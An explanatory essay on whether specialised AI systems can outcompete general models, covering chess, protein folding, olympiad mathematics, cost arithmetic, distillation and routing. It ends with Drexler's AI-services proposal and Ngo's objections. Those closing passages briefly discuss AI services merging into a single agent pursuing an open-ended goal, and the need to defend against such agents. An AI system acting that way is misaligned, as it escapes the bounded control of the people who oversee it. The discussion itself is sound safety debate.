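The experiment shows that a tiny network can learn something about chess on a home computer, but it is weak evidence that small models beat large ones. Rosenblat reports no games and no comparison with a general model on the same positions. Predicting human moves is also a different skill from playing well, because a perfect predictor of a beginner's moves would play like a beginner. For a very rough comparison, AI Central's *Experience Beats Analysis* reports that Maia, a research engine built to imitate people,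 predicts up to 75% of a player's moves after being adapted to that player.

A model with a language model's design can play strong chess if it is trained entirely on chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a model with the same type of architecture as Meta's Llama. The model won or drew more than half of its games against a Stockfish opponent rated at about 2500, far below the engine's full strength.

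### A language model with an engine inside

Queen shows how much a language model can gain from a specialised network. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a Leela network of 240 million parameters, which reads the board, to a general language model of about 3 billion parameters, which writes the explanation. The connections let the language model use Leela's internal activity as it writes each word.

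The researchers first trained these connections on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Training on 15,000 positions with explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol then brought Queen's rating to 1782. In each of seven further rounds, Queen explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merged the explanations into one, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish helped filter out bad moves. By the end, Queen's rating had risen by 915 points.

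Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) emphasises how badly the language model played without Leela. It also gives the Leela network's own rating as 2987. Queen's final rating was 2697, so it lost almost 300 points in turning Leela's output into words. The 514 rating should be compared with Queen's earlier rating of 1782 rather than its final one, because the researchers removed Leela at that earlier stage. The model without Leela lost all 32 of its games, so its true strength may be lower than 514.

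Queen may be a poor choice for someone who wants to understand a lost endgame. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol graded Queen's explanations of chess ideas 2.76, Gemini's 3.30 and its own 3.61. Sol's grades may be biased towards its own explanations, but it also graded Gemini's above Queen's. A general model could close much of the gap in playing strength by calling a chess engine. It could then explain the engine's moves, although it might explain them wrongly.

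### What AlphaFold knows about proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's typical error for a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

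AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences, so that each column shows which amino acid each species has at the same position. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and touches position 85, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two will repel, and the protein may work again only if position 85 becomes positive. Two columns that tend to change together are therefore a sign that the positions are close in the folded protein.

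The network also has geometry built into it. It keeps information about every pair of amino acids and updates it using third amino acids, because the distances between any three must form a possible triangle. If two amino acids are each 5 ångströms from a third, they can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. A protein with 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triangles. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and computes its position and orientation.

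DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 100,000 measured structures, and later added some of the network's own confident predictions. A general model could be trained on every paper about a protein and still lack most of this information, because papers describe the structure in words and the coordinates are in the archive.

Some of AlphaFold's special design may be unnecessary. Meta's ESMFold, which Lin and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, replaced aligned sequences from related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, scoring 0.68 on the CASP proteins against AlphaFold 2's 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2025, Apple's SimpleFold came closer to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with mostly standard network layers and no special treatment of triangles,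 but it was trained on millions of structures that earlier specialised systems had predicted.

All of these systems were built for proteins. The protein scores reported for general models such as Intern-S1-Pro mostly measure how well they answer questions, which is a different task from predicting the position of every atom. To show that a general model had caught up, its developer would need to test it on the same unpublished structures as the specialised systems.

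General models can use these systems without matching them. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025) describes how several copies of GPT-4o planned a search for small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They chose specialised tools, including a version of AlphaFold, to make the predictions about proteins, and wrote much of the code to connect them. The project produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests found two that bound better to recent variants.

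### From silver in Lean to gold in plain English

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, which is in the silver range and one point short of gold.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. A language model proposed steps, Lean checked them, and the system learned from the proofs that worked, much as AlphaZero had learned chess from its own games. Few olympiad problems exist in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. When AlphaProof met a hard problem, it generated variations and practised on those first. It solved three of the olympiad problems, but it took up to three days on at least one of them, and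 people had to translate the questions into Lean by hand.

AlphaGeometry 2 divided the work differently. A conventional program derived everything that followed from a diagram, and a language model suggested a new point or line whenever the program got stuck. For example, it is easy to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles after drawing a line from the corner where those sides meet to the midpoint of the third side, because the line splits the triangle into two matching halves. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

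A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language, within the students' time limit and without a person translating the questions. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI used three former medallists. OpenAI described its entry as a general reasoning model, and Google said it had given Gemini extra training in mathematics.

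Specialised provers had improved too. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle also produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems, as did ByteDance's Seed-Prover with extra time. The general models had therefore caught up with specialised systems but had not clearly overtaken them. The general models' greater advantage was that anyone could give them a problem in its original wording.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated. Tier 4 problems require an answer that a program can check, whereas a prover such as AlphaProof searches for a proof of a given statement, so the score doesn't show whether Astra or a prover would be better at proving theorems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record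 of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

General models now also write Lean proofs, including Astra's proofs for the open Erdős problems, which removes what used to be the clearest difference between them and specialised provers. The difference is also shrinking because provers such as Seed-Prover are built on large language models. The official Erdős test included no specialised provers, so it doesn't show whether one could do better on the same budget.

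### What protects a specialised system

Four conditions help to explain why the three tasks turned out differently.

| | Chess | Protein structures | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful data is outside ordinary text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact simulator or checker | Yes, the rules | No, only measurement | Yes, for proofs in Lean |
| Needs millions of cheap evaluations | Yes | Only for large surveys | Less often |
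| Gains from a special architecture | Large | Large at first, perhaps shrinking | Large in geometry, smaller elsewhere |

A specialised system trained on data other than ordinary text, such as protein sequences or chess positions, has an advantage as long as developers of general models leave that data out. They could include it, but that would leave less of the network's capacity for everything else. Mathematicians write their ideas in words and symbols, so a general model's ordinary training already includes much of what it needs for mathematics.

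An exact checker gives specialised systems only limited protection from general competitors, because anyone can use it. The rules of chess let an engine generate any number of games and learn from who won, and AlphaProof used Lean in a similar way. Developers of general models can also reward them for proofs that Lean accepts, or for correct final answers, and this may improve the models' reasoning in other subjects.

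The need to evaluate each position with little compute is harder for a general model to overcome. The Stockfish project says that version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At $4.25 per million tokens, a general model that used just one token to score each position would cost $2,125 to match one second of this search. In practice, a general model considers a few moves carefully. This approach also works well for mathematical proofs, where one good idea can replace a long search.

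A specialised architecture helps most when data or computation is scarce. AlphaFold had only about a hundred thousand measured structures to learn from, but it didn't have to learn from them that the distances between three points form a triangle. SimpleFold could do without this help partly because it also trained on millions of predicted structures. Stockfish's design saves computation rather than data, and it will stay useful as long as examining more positions wins more games.

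### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the system. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving as computation grows.

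Sutton's essay is about general methods, and a general method can produce a very specialised system. AlphaZero, which followed Sutton's advice almost perfectly, is an example. DeepMind used the same method to train it for chess, Go and shogi, with a separate network for each game. Each network learned by playing itself, without human games, and could play nothing else. The essay therefore does not imply that general models will beat specialised ones, though *A Generalist Agent*, the paper on Gato, came close to saying so. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson*, the paper claimed that generic models tend to overtake specialised approaches eventually.

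Carlini tested the lesson on chess itself. He adapted Stockfish to run on a 1996 desktop computer and had it play 100 games against Crafty, a 1996 engine running on a modern computer. Stockfish won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5. Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 rating points that engines have gained since 1996 to better programming and the rest to faster hardware.

More than half of the gain came from ideas instead of computing power, but those ideas were more efficient search and trained networks, which are the methods Sutton recommends. The old computer could run such a network but could never have trained it on billions of positions. Stockfish's recent versions are a better counterexample to his view, because their developers made them stronger with human chess knowledge, adding inputs for threatened pieces and for pairs of pawns. They later removed some of the threat inputs as redundant.

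Protein structure prediction only partly fits the lesson. AlphaFold 2 won with a lot of built-in knowledge, and later systems needed less of it as more data became available. Their methods are more general, but they are still specialised models that predict only molecular structures. In mathematics, both the method and the model became more general, because training on text and checkable problems improves a model's mathematics and many of its other abilities.

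A general model may also get the benefits of a specialised system by building one. Carlini had Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 write the code for his experiment. The chess engine they adapted for a thirty-year-old processor has an estimated rating of 3300, which is probably far above what any of the three could achieve by choosing the moves themselves.

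## The cost of one large model and of many small ones

The chess engine Stockfish plays better than a general model and is cheaper to run. For much office work, a general model is already good enough, so lower cost may be the only reason to build a specialised one. In that case, its users have to save at least as much on running costs as it cost to make.

### Paying for training once

Suppose companies want to automate n tasks, such as translating documents, driving cars and stacking boxes. If they train a separate system for each task at a cost of S each, they pay nS. If someone trains one general model at a fixed cost of F and then adapts it at a cost of a per task, the total is F + na.

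The table uses deliberately enormous figures to show the difference. Each separate system costs $1 trillion, the general model costs $999 billion, and each adaptation costs $1 billion.

| Tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

With these figures, a general model would also make automation arrive suddenly. Companies that had to train separate systems would start with the most profitable tasks and take decades to reach the rest. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until someone had spent the $999 billion, and then almost anything for another $1 billion per task. Adapting the model would easily be worthwhile even for a task worth $5 billion, which would never justify training a separate system.

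The argument depends on S being close to F. The general model is cheaper when the number of tasks, n, is greater than F / (S − a), which is 1 in this example. If a separate system cost only $10 billion, that threshold would be 111 tasks. S is also a hundredth of F in Drexler's estimate that one large model costs as much to train as 100 smaller ones.

Whether many small models cost less than one large one therefore depends mainly on how much general training each task needs. Chess needs almost none, and Stockfish plays it without any training in English. A system that answers doctors' questions needs a lot, and a developer who started from scratch would have to pay for all of it again. This is why developers usually make specialised language models by fine-tuning general ones. Their choice is between using a general model as it is and paying to adapt it.

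### Few companies, but not necessarily few models

High fixed costs also affect how many companies can compete. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, divide the cost of a large model into a high fixed cost for computing, data and staff, a much lower cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost for each use. A company that sells q tokens has an average cost per token of

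F/q + v

where v is the cost of producing one more token. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Spread over 1 trillion tokens, that is $100 per million tokens, but over 100 trillion it is only $1. A newcomer with few customers therefore has to charge more than an established company or sell at a loss.

They also find economies of scope, because the same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code. They argue that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, since rivals that train large models for the same tasks duplicate the expense, but that it could also overcharge its customers. They expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models and many to compete in less advanced ones, which need less computing power and less scarce expertise.

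Competition among the leading developers has been stronger than this suggests. An article published by INET, an economics research institute, describes fierce competition among at least 14 companies in October 2024. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, still think that economies of scale and scope could lead to market concentration. For now, investors seem willing to pay the fixed cost at many companies.

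This argument is about companies more than models. Vipra and Korinek's economies of scope include what one company saves by sharing staff, data and computing power among several models for different uses. A market with three companies could therefore still have thousands of specialised models, most of them derived from a few general ones. Vipra and Korinek warn that all these derived models could inherit the same errors, a risk that F + na leaves out.

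### When a specialised model pays for itself

Running costs favour smaller models, because a large model does more computation per token even when the task is easy. If a specialised model costs M to make, it pays for itself after Q tokens:

Q = M / (p − c)

Here p is the price per token of the general model it replaces, and c is its own cost per token.

The newsletter Big Technology lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Meta's Muse Spark costs $1.25 and $4.25. Muse Spark is also a general model, but its price is a rough guide to what a small specialised model might cost to run. If making the specialised model costs $2 million, Q is $2 million divided by the $45.75 difference in price per million output tokens, or about 44 billion output tokens.

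Savings on input tokens would help the company recover its $2 million sooner. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5 cents at Astra's prices and just under half a cent at Muse Spark's. At that difference, the company would break even after about 50 million requests, or 136,000 a day for a year. A large bank's customer service might handle that many, but few hospitals would.

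The result depends heavily on the price of the model being replaced. The $2.25 in the table's third row is an invented figure.

| Price of the general model per million tokens | Cost of the specialised model per million tokens | Tokens needed to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (Astra's output) | $4.25 | 44 billion |
| $29.50 (the same after a 41% price cut) | $4.25 | 79 billion |
| $4.25 (Muse Spark's output) | $2.25 | 1 trillion |
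| $0.68 (average paid by American businesses) | $0 | 2.9 trillion |

Fortune (2026), using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. This average is far below Astra's prices, presumably because businesses pay for much more input than output and buy many of their tokens from cheaper models. At $0.68, even a specialised model that cost nothing to run would have to process almost 3 trillion tokens to recover $2 million.

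A specialised model can therefore pay for itself quickly if the alternative is the most expensive general model. It is much harder to justify if the alternative is a cheap general model, because it saves so little money.

### Distilling a single task

The other way to break even sooner is to make the specialised model for less than $2 million. Distillation can lower the cost this far because a large general model can supply the training examples. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, describes how a company could gradually replace a large model this way.

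The company first records the requests its software sends to the large model and the responses it gets back. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes private information and groups similar requests, such as those to extract dates from invoices. It then picks a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on that group's examples, sometimes using distillation. As new requests come in, it repeats the process.

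The computing needed to train a small model on a large model's answers can be very cheap. If the large model writes 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, those 100 million tokens cost $5,000 at Astra's output price. Belcak and colleagues say that fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on a graphics chip. Most of the cost is then probably paying people to prepare the data and test the result. If everything came to $50,000, the small model would need to replace only about 1.1 billion of Astra's output tokens to pay for itself.

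A student model does not gain all of its teacher's abilities. Vipra and Korinek discuss Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained on ChatGPT's answers. Later research found that such models could imitate larger ones on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. This matters less for a model that only reads invoices, unless it receives another kind of document.

### Small models in agents

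Belcak and colleagues think small models are best suited to agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that books a trip might call its model once to understand the request, again to search for flights, and again to fill in a form. Most of these calls are simple and repetitive, so the agent uses only a small part of what a general model can do.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 this meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning can also teach a small model to answer in exactly the format that an AI agent's other software expects, while a general model that knows many formats may occasionally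 use the wrong one.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates what share of the calls to large models in three open-source agents a specialised small model could handle reliably. The estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. The paper did not test these estimates by replacing the models.

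If every call to a given model costs the same and a small model is 20 times cheaper, these shares imply savings of 57%, 38% and 67%. Even a free small model would save only 60%, 40% and 70%, because the remaining calls would still go to the large one. Enabling small models to handle more calls would therefore save more than making them cheaper.

Belcak and colleagues say the most common objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a specialised task. They reply that this comparison ignores fine-tuning and designs made specially for small models. A small model is also cheap enough to run that it can use more computation on each answer. Finally, they argue that an agent breaks a problem into steps so simple that deep understanding hardly helps.

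But small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and fails if any call goes wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of calls right completes 98% of tasks, while one that gets 99% right completes only 82%. If each call has 2,000 input and 500 output tokens, the cheaper model saves about 81 cents per task at the prices above. It also fails 16 more tasks in every 100, so the saving is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about $5. A failure that takes an employee ten minutes to fix could easily cost more.

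Another objection is that large, shared services are more efficient. A provider with millions of customers can keep its chips busy all day, while a company's invoice model may sit idle at night. Suppose a server costs $4 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour. A million tokens costs $0.40 if the server is always busy but $8 if it is busy 5% of the time, which is more than Muse Spark's output price. Belcak and colleagues accept that this could outweigh the advantage of small models in some cases, and say "the jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help. Adapters on a shared base model also reduce the problem, because one server can switch between many specialised models.

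"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also concedes that large models have a head start, since companies have already invested heavily in the infrastructure for them. The paper invited criticism and promised to publish it, but the one letter on NVIDIA's discussion page supports the paper. Its writer points out that many banks cannot send personal data to an outside model. For these banks, a small model on their own computers may be worth having even if it costs more per token.

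### Routing between models

A company that wants to use both cheap and expensive models needs a router. If it sends a share s of its tokens to a model that costs c and the rest to one that costs p, the average cost is

s × c + (1 − s) × p

If 90% of tokens go to a cheap model at $4.25 per million and 10% go to an expensive one at $50, the average price is $8.83 per million, 82% less than using the expensive model for everything. The expensive model still accounts for 57% of the bill. Hard requests usually need longer answers, which reduces the saving. If each hard request uses five times as many tokens as an easy one, sending 90% of requests to the cheap model saves only 59%.

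The router has to estimate how hard a request is before either model has answered it. Alternatively, the cheap model can answer first, and the expensive one can take over if that answer fails a check. Checking is simple for code, which a computer can run, but difficult for legal advice. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning and judgements that affect safety.

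OpenAI's router, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, shows how difficult routing requests can be with a general audience. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, it chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the request's type and complexity, the tools needed and instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour.

Many users disliked the change. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o, the earlier model, for paying users and said it had fixed bugs in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told the magazine he suspected GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one request to different models. Heise online's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* reports that users could also choose the mode themselves within about a week.

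In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free and $5 plans and made the fast model their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. But it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because people preferred quick answers to better ones.

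A router can therefore make a service more expensive. If a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a quick one, raising its share from 1% to 7% would increase the average cost per answer by about half. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router at the time, and OpenAI later merged its quick and slower models for them.

These problems are less serious inside a business. An agent's programmer knows which step extracts a date and which one plans the whole task, and can assign a model to each in advance rather than guess from a user's message which model is needed.

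### Microsoft's specialist models

Microsoft has built a system like this for computer security, called MDASH, in which more than 100 agents find, check and fix flaws in software. In July 2026, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) announced a specialised model for finding these flaws. Microsoft designed the model to handle up to 90% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%.

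The combination scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws in large bodies of code. The four rivals in Microsoft's comparison scored between 83.2% and 85.6%, and the company puts its lead over Anthropic's Mythos at 12 points. But the score is for the whole system, which includes a large general model and a lot of specialised software. Microsoft would need to compare MDASH with and without the specialised model to find out what that model contributes.

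Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote two days later in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that the system beat Mythos "at 50% of the cost", but he does not explain what this is half of. In the original announcement, the 50% saving is relative to Microsoft's own previous version of MDASH, which used three OpenAI models. One of these was already a smaller model, which may be part of the reason that giving 90% of the tasks to a cheaper model saved only half.

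Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model has 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active at a time. It therefore needs about as much computation per token as a small model, which makes it cheap to run. But at one byte per parameter it takes up 137 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop, so it would not count as small under Belcak and colleagues' definition.

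Microsoft also made this model by fine-tuning its programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash. The company trained the same programming model further for Excel and says the result performs about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. This approach is close to F + na, with one expensive base model and several cheap adaptations. Microsoft's specialised models therefore still depend on broader training.

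Suleyman also reports that Microsoft's image model reduces the cost of computing in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and that its voice model saves up to 89% in call-centre software. These are the company's own figures, and they are maximums, so typical savings are lower. Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, doubts that Microsoft's models can match the performance of the OpenAI models they partly replace.

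Microsoft can expect to recover the cost of a specialised model more easily than most companies. Millions of developers have used its coding model since June, and 170,000 medical providers use the product that contains its transcription model. The company also has a reason besides cost to build its own models. Suleyman argues that a business must be able to replace any model it depends on, because a security incident or a political dispute could make one unavailable.

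### Cheaper models that are still general

Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that frontier models, the most advanced ones, accounted for 45% of the tokens Ramp's business customers used at the start of September 2026. That share was down from a peak of 53% in August but still higher than at the start of July. Some companies told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their employees.

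Big Technology describes the same figures as shares of "AI dollars", but Ramp measured tokens. If frontier models cost ten times as much per token as the others, a fall from 53% to 45% of tokens would reduce their share of spending only from 92% to 89%. Fortune does report that the top 1% of customers cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. These customers account for about 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

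Most of the models that Ramp calls "standard", its alternative to the frontier, are smaller or older general models, so this trend does not show a move towards specialised ones. Kharazian says that open-source and Chinese models do not account for the trend. Only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI use platforms that offer open-source models, which companies often start from when they fine-tune their own.

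The figures are better evidence that many tasks don't need the most capable model. They also cover only businesses that use Ramp, and a change over one month could soon reverse. The heaviest users of AI do tend to combine specialised tools, such as voice agents, with several frontier models and open-source ones, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*.

### How long an advantage lasts

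A specialised model can also lose its advantage before it has paid for itself. The $2 million model has to replace 44 billion tokens to recover its cost. That is about 3.7 billion a month if it stays useful for a year, but 14.7 billion a month if a better general model takes its place after three months.

In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) describe how Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with Fireworks AI to improve a cheap Chinese model called Kimi 2.6. They had it attempt legal tasks, discarded the wrong answers and trained it on the right ones. Its performance rose by almost 40%, to the level of the leading general models, at an eleventh of the cost. But a new Opus model, which Anthropic had released a few days before Harvey and Fireworks published their results,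 scored higher on the same tests.

Harvey could no longer claim that its model matched the new Opus in quality, but the model was still cheaper. A law firm that needs the best answer would choose Opus, while one that reviews thousands of routine contracts might still prefer Harvey's model.

The investment firm Bridgewater may have found a longer-lasting advantage. It first asked its experts to write detailed instructions for general models, but the models' accuracy stayed below 80%. It then worked with Thinking Machines, an AI company, to fine-tune a model on how its own investors approach problems. The fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy, made almost 30% fewer errors than the leading general models and cost one-fourteenth as much to run.

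Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead could last because it depends on knowledge that only Bridgewater has. A new general model may reason better, but its developer cannot train it on judgements that Bridgewater keeps private. Bridgewater's own model started as the general model Qwen3-235B, and the firm could repeat the same fine-tuning on a newer one. Private knowledge is therefore a lasting reason to specialise, even though any particular specialised model may need replacing every few months.

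### Common tasks and rare ones

Developers of general models earn most from tasks that many customers share. Suppose it costs $1 million to make a model better at one task. An email improvement worth 50 cents a year to each of 10 million users is worth $5 million a year in total. A quarrying improvement worth $1,000 a year to each of 500 companies is worth only $500,000 a year. A developer would choose to improve email, even though each quarry company would gain 2,000 times as much as each email user.

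TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* argues that this leaves a gap in the market for specialised systems, although it predicts that the large providers will move into specialised fields as general AI becomes a commodity. Its author runs a company that sells specialised AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his examples are clear. One of his company's systems measures the size of rocks on a quarry's conveyor belt, and it found hidden stoppages that took up 5 to 10% of operating hours. Another maps erosion in peatland from aerial photographs. Neither task has much public training data or many customers.

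But general models can also make rare tasks cheaper to automate. Someone who needs a summary of an obscure kind of report can describe the task to a model trained for other purposes, even if the model's developer doesn't know the task exists. Developers also hire experts to add specialised knowledge to their training data, so a general model can do more tasks without any work by the customer.

Tasks that few customers share and that depend on unusual data, such as readings from a quarry's machines, are the most likely to be left out. A large quarrying company can pay to adapt a model to its own records, but a small one with the same problem may have too little data, money or technical staff. Developers of general models have little reason to solve it.

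## Drexler's proposal of many AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the University of Oxford, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, which together could do anything that one artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. He based this forecast on the idea that AI systems could build specialised systems cheaply, so that even a small quarrying company with an unusual problem could afford one. Many safety researchers at the time pictured AGI as a single agent that pursued its own goals and kept rewriting itself to become more capable. Drexler thought services would come first and leave little reason to build such an agent.

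### Services that build services

A service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Drexler's main example is translation, where the service takes in text, returns the translation and then stops. A service can also provide results to another machine, like the component that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car.

A fixed list of services would not amount to general intelligence, because someone would eventually need a task done that was not on the list. Drexler therefore treats developing new services as a service too. When a new need arises, this service trains a new system or combines existing ones. On this view, general ability is the ability to develop new abilities, and it belongs to the whole collection of services.

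The collection of services could also improve itself. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. Better services would then help build even better ones, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

A service can do one job and still know a great deal. Drexler thought, for example, that a translator would benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. One of his services could therefore be a network trained on almost everything, so his proposal is mainly about dividing up tasks rather than knowledge.

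### A translator for a hospital

Drexler lists the kinds of work involved in developing a service. Suppose a hospital wants to translate its discharge letters into Vietnamese. One service interprets the request and uses a model of what people care about to work out that a wrong dose is much worse than a clumsy sentence. Another asks the hospital whether to keep the brand names of drugs. A third suggests ways to build the translator, such as adapting an existing one, and others develop it and test it on sample letters.

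The hospital then runs a translator that does not change as it works. Separate services monitor it, collect complaints from patients and nurses, and use them to prepare an upgrade. If a hundred hospitals use the translator, the developers can learn from all their complaints and send every hospital the same improved version.

Drexler argued that a single self-improving agent would add little to a system of many AI services. A translation service does not need the tools used to develop it, and its developers can use far more data and computation for training than any one job would justify. Developers of self-driving cars, his example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. An agent that could learn anything would still need time and data to learn each skill. Drexler also thought that anyone able to build such an agent could build the services more easily and with less risk.

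These arguments are stronger against a single agent than against a single model. Developers of general models also separate training from use, so Drexler's case for that separation does not show that each service needs its own network.

### Ngo's and Shah's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the idea with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services could probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that services could compete with a unified system in the long run.

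Ngo argues that many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, it is unclear what the first could usefully pass to the second. He accepts that an intelligent system may have separate parts, but he expects training to find better parts, and better connections between them, than people could specify.

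Drexler thinks complex work has a structure, whatever performs it. A single network that designed aircraft would have to recreate divisions such as the one between the wing and the engine inside itself, where nobody could inspect them. This is a good reply for engineering, where people already divide the work, but a weaker reply to Ngo's essay.

Ngo also points out that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, combining the services is probably more efficient, particularly if the combined system can learn new tasks without retraining. The high fixed cost of training, discussed earlier, supports this objection. Rohin Shah, in a summary of the report also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that systems trained on a whole task at once have tended to beat systems that people designed in stages, as happened in computer vision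 and language. He expected services to come first, but he thought a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler accepts that training on a whole task works well, but sees it as a way to build one service. He thinks broad ability is best built by combining systems that each do one thing well. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large a task one network can usefully learn, which experiments can test.

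Ngo's other main worry is that companies will want agents. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has a reason to do without the executive. The company's AI services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

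Something also has to choose and combine the services. An overseer that did this for any task would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, so it might resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, but this would work only if the overseer's task can be divided.

In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. Shah thought Drexler would answer that the agent would not be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that, in that case, the report would not need to discuss at length how to defend the world against such agents.

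### Drexler's forecast four years later

Drexler reviewed his forecast four years later, after GPT-4's release. He thought his general picture of AI development matched reality quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had expected. His specific predictions had mixed results.

| Prediction in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will reach people as many services for particular tasks | Right |
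| Development will stay separate from use | Mostly right, since most models do not learn as they work |
| AI will help to develop AI | Right, as language models were already writing training data for other models |
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | Mostly wrong, since one general model can provide many services |
| There will be little reason to build general agents | Wrong about demand, since many developers want to build them |

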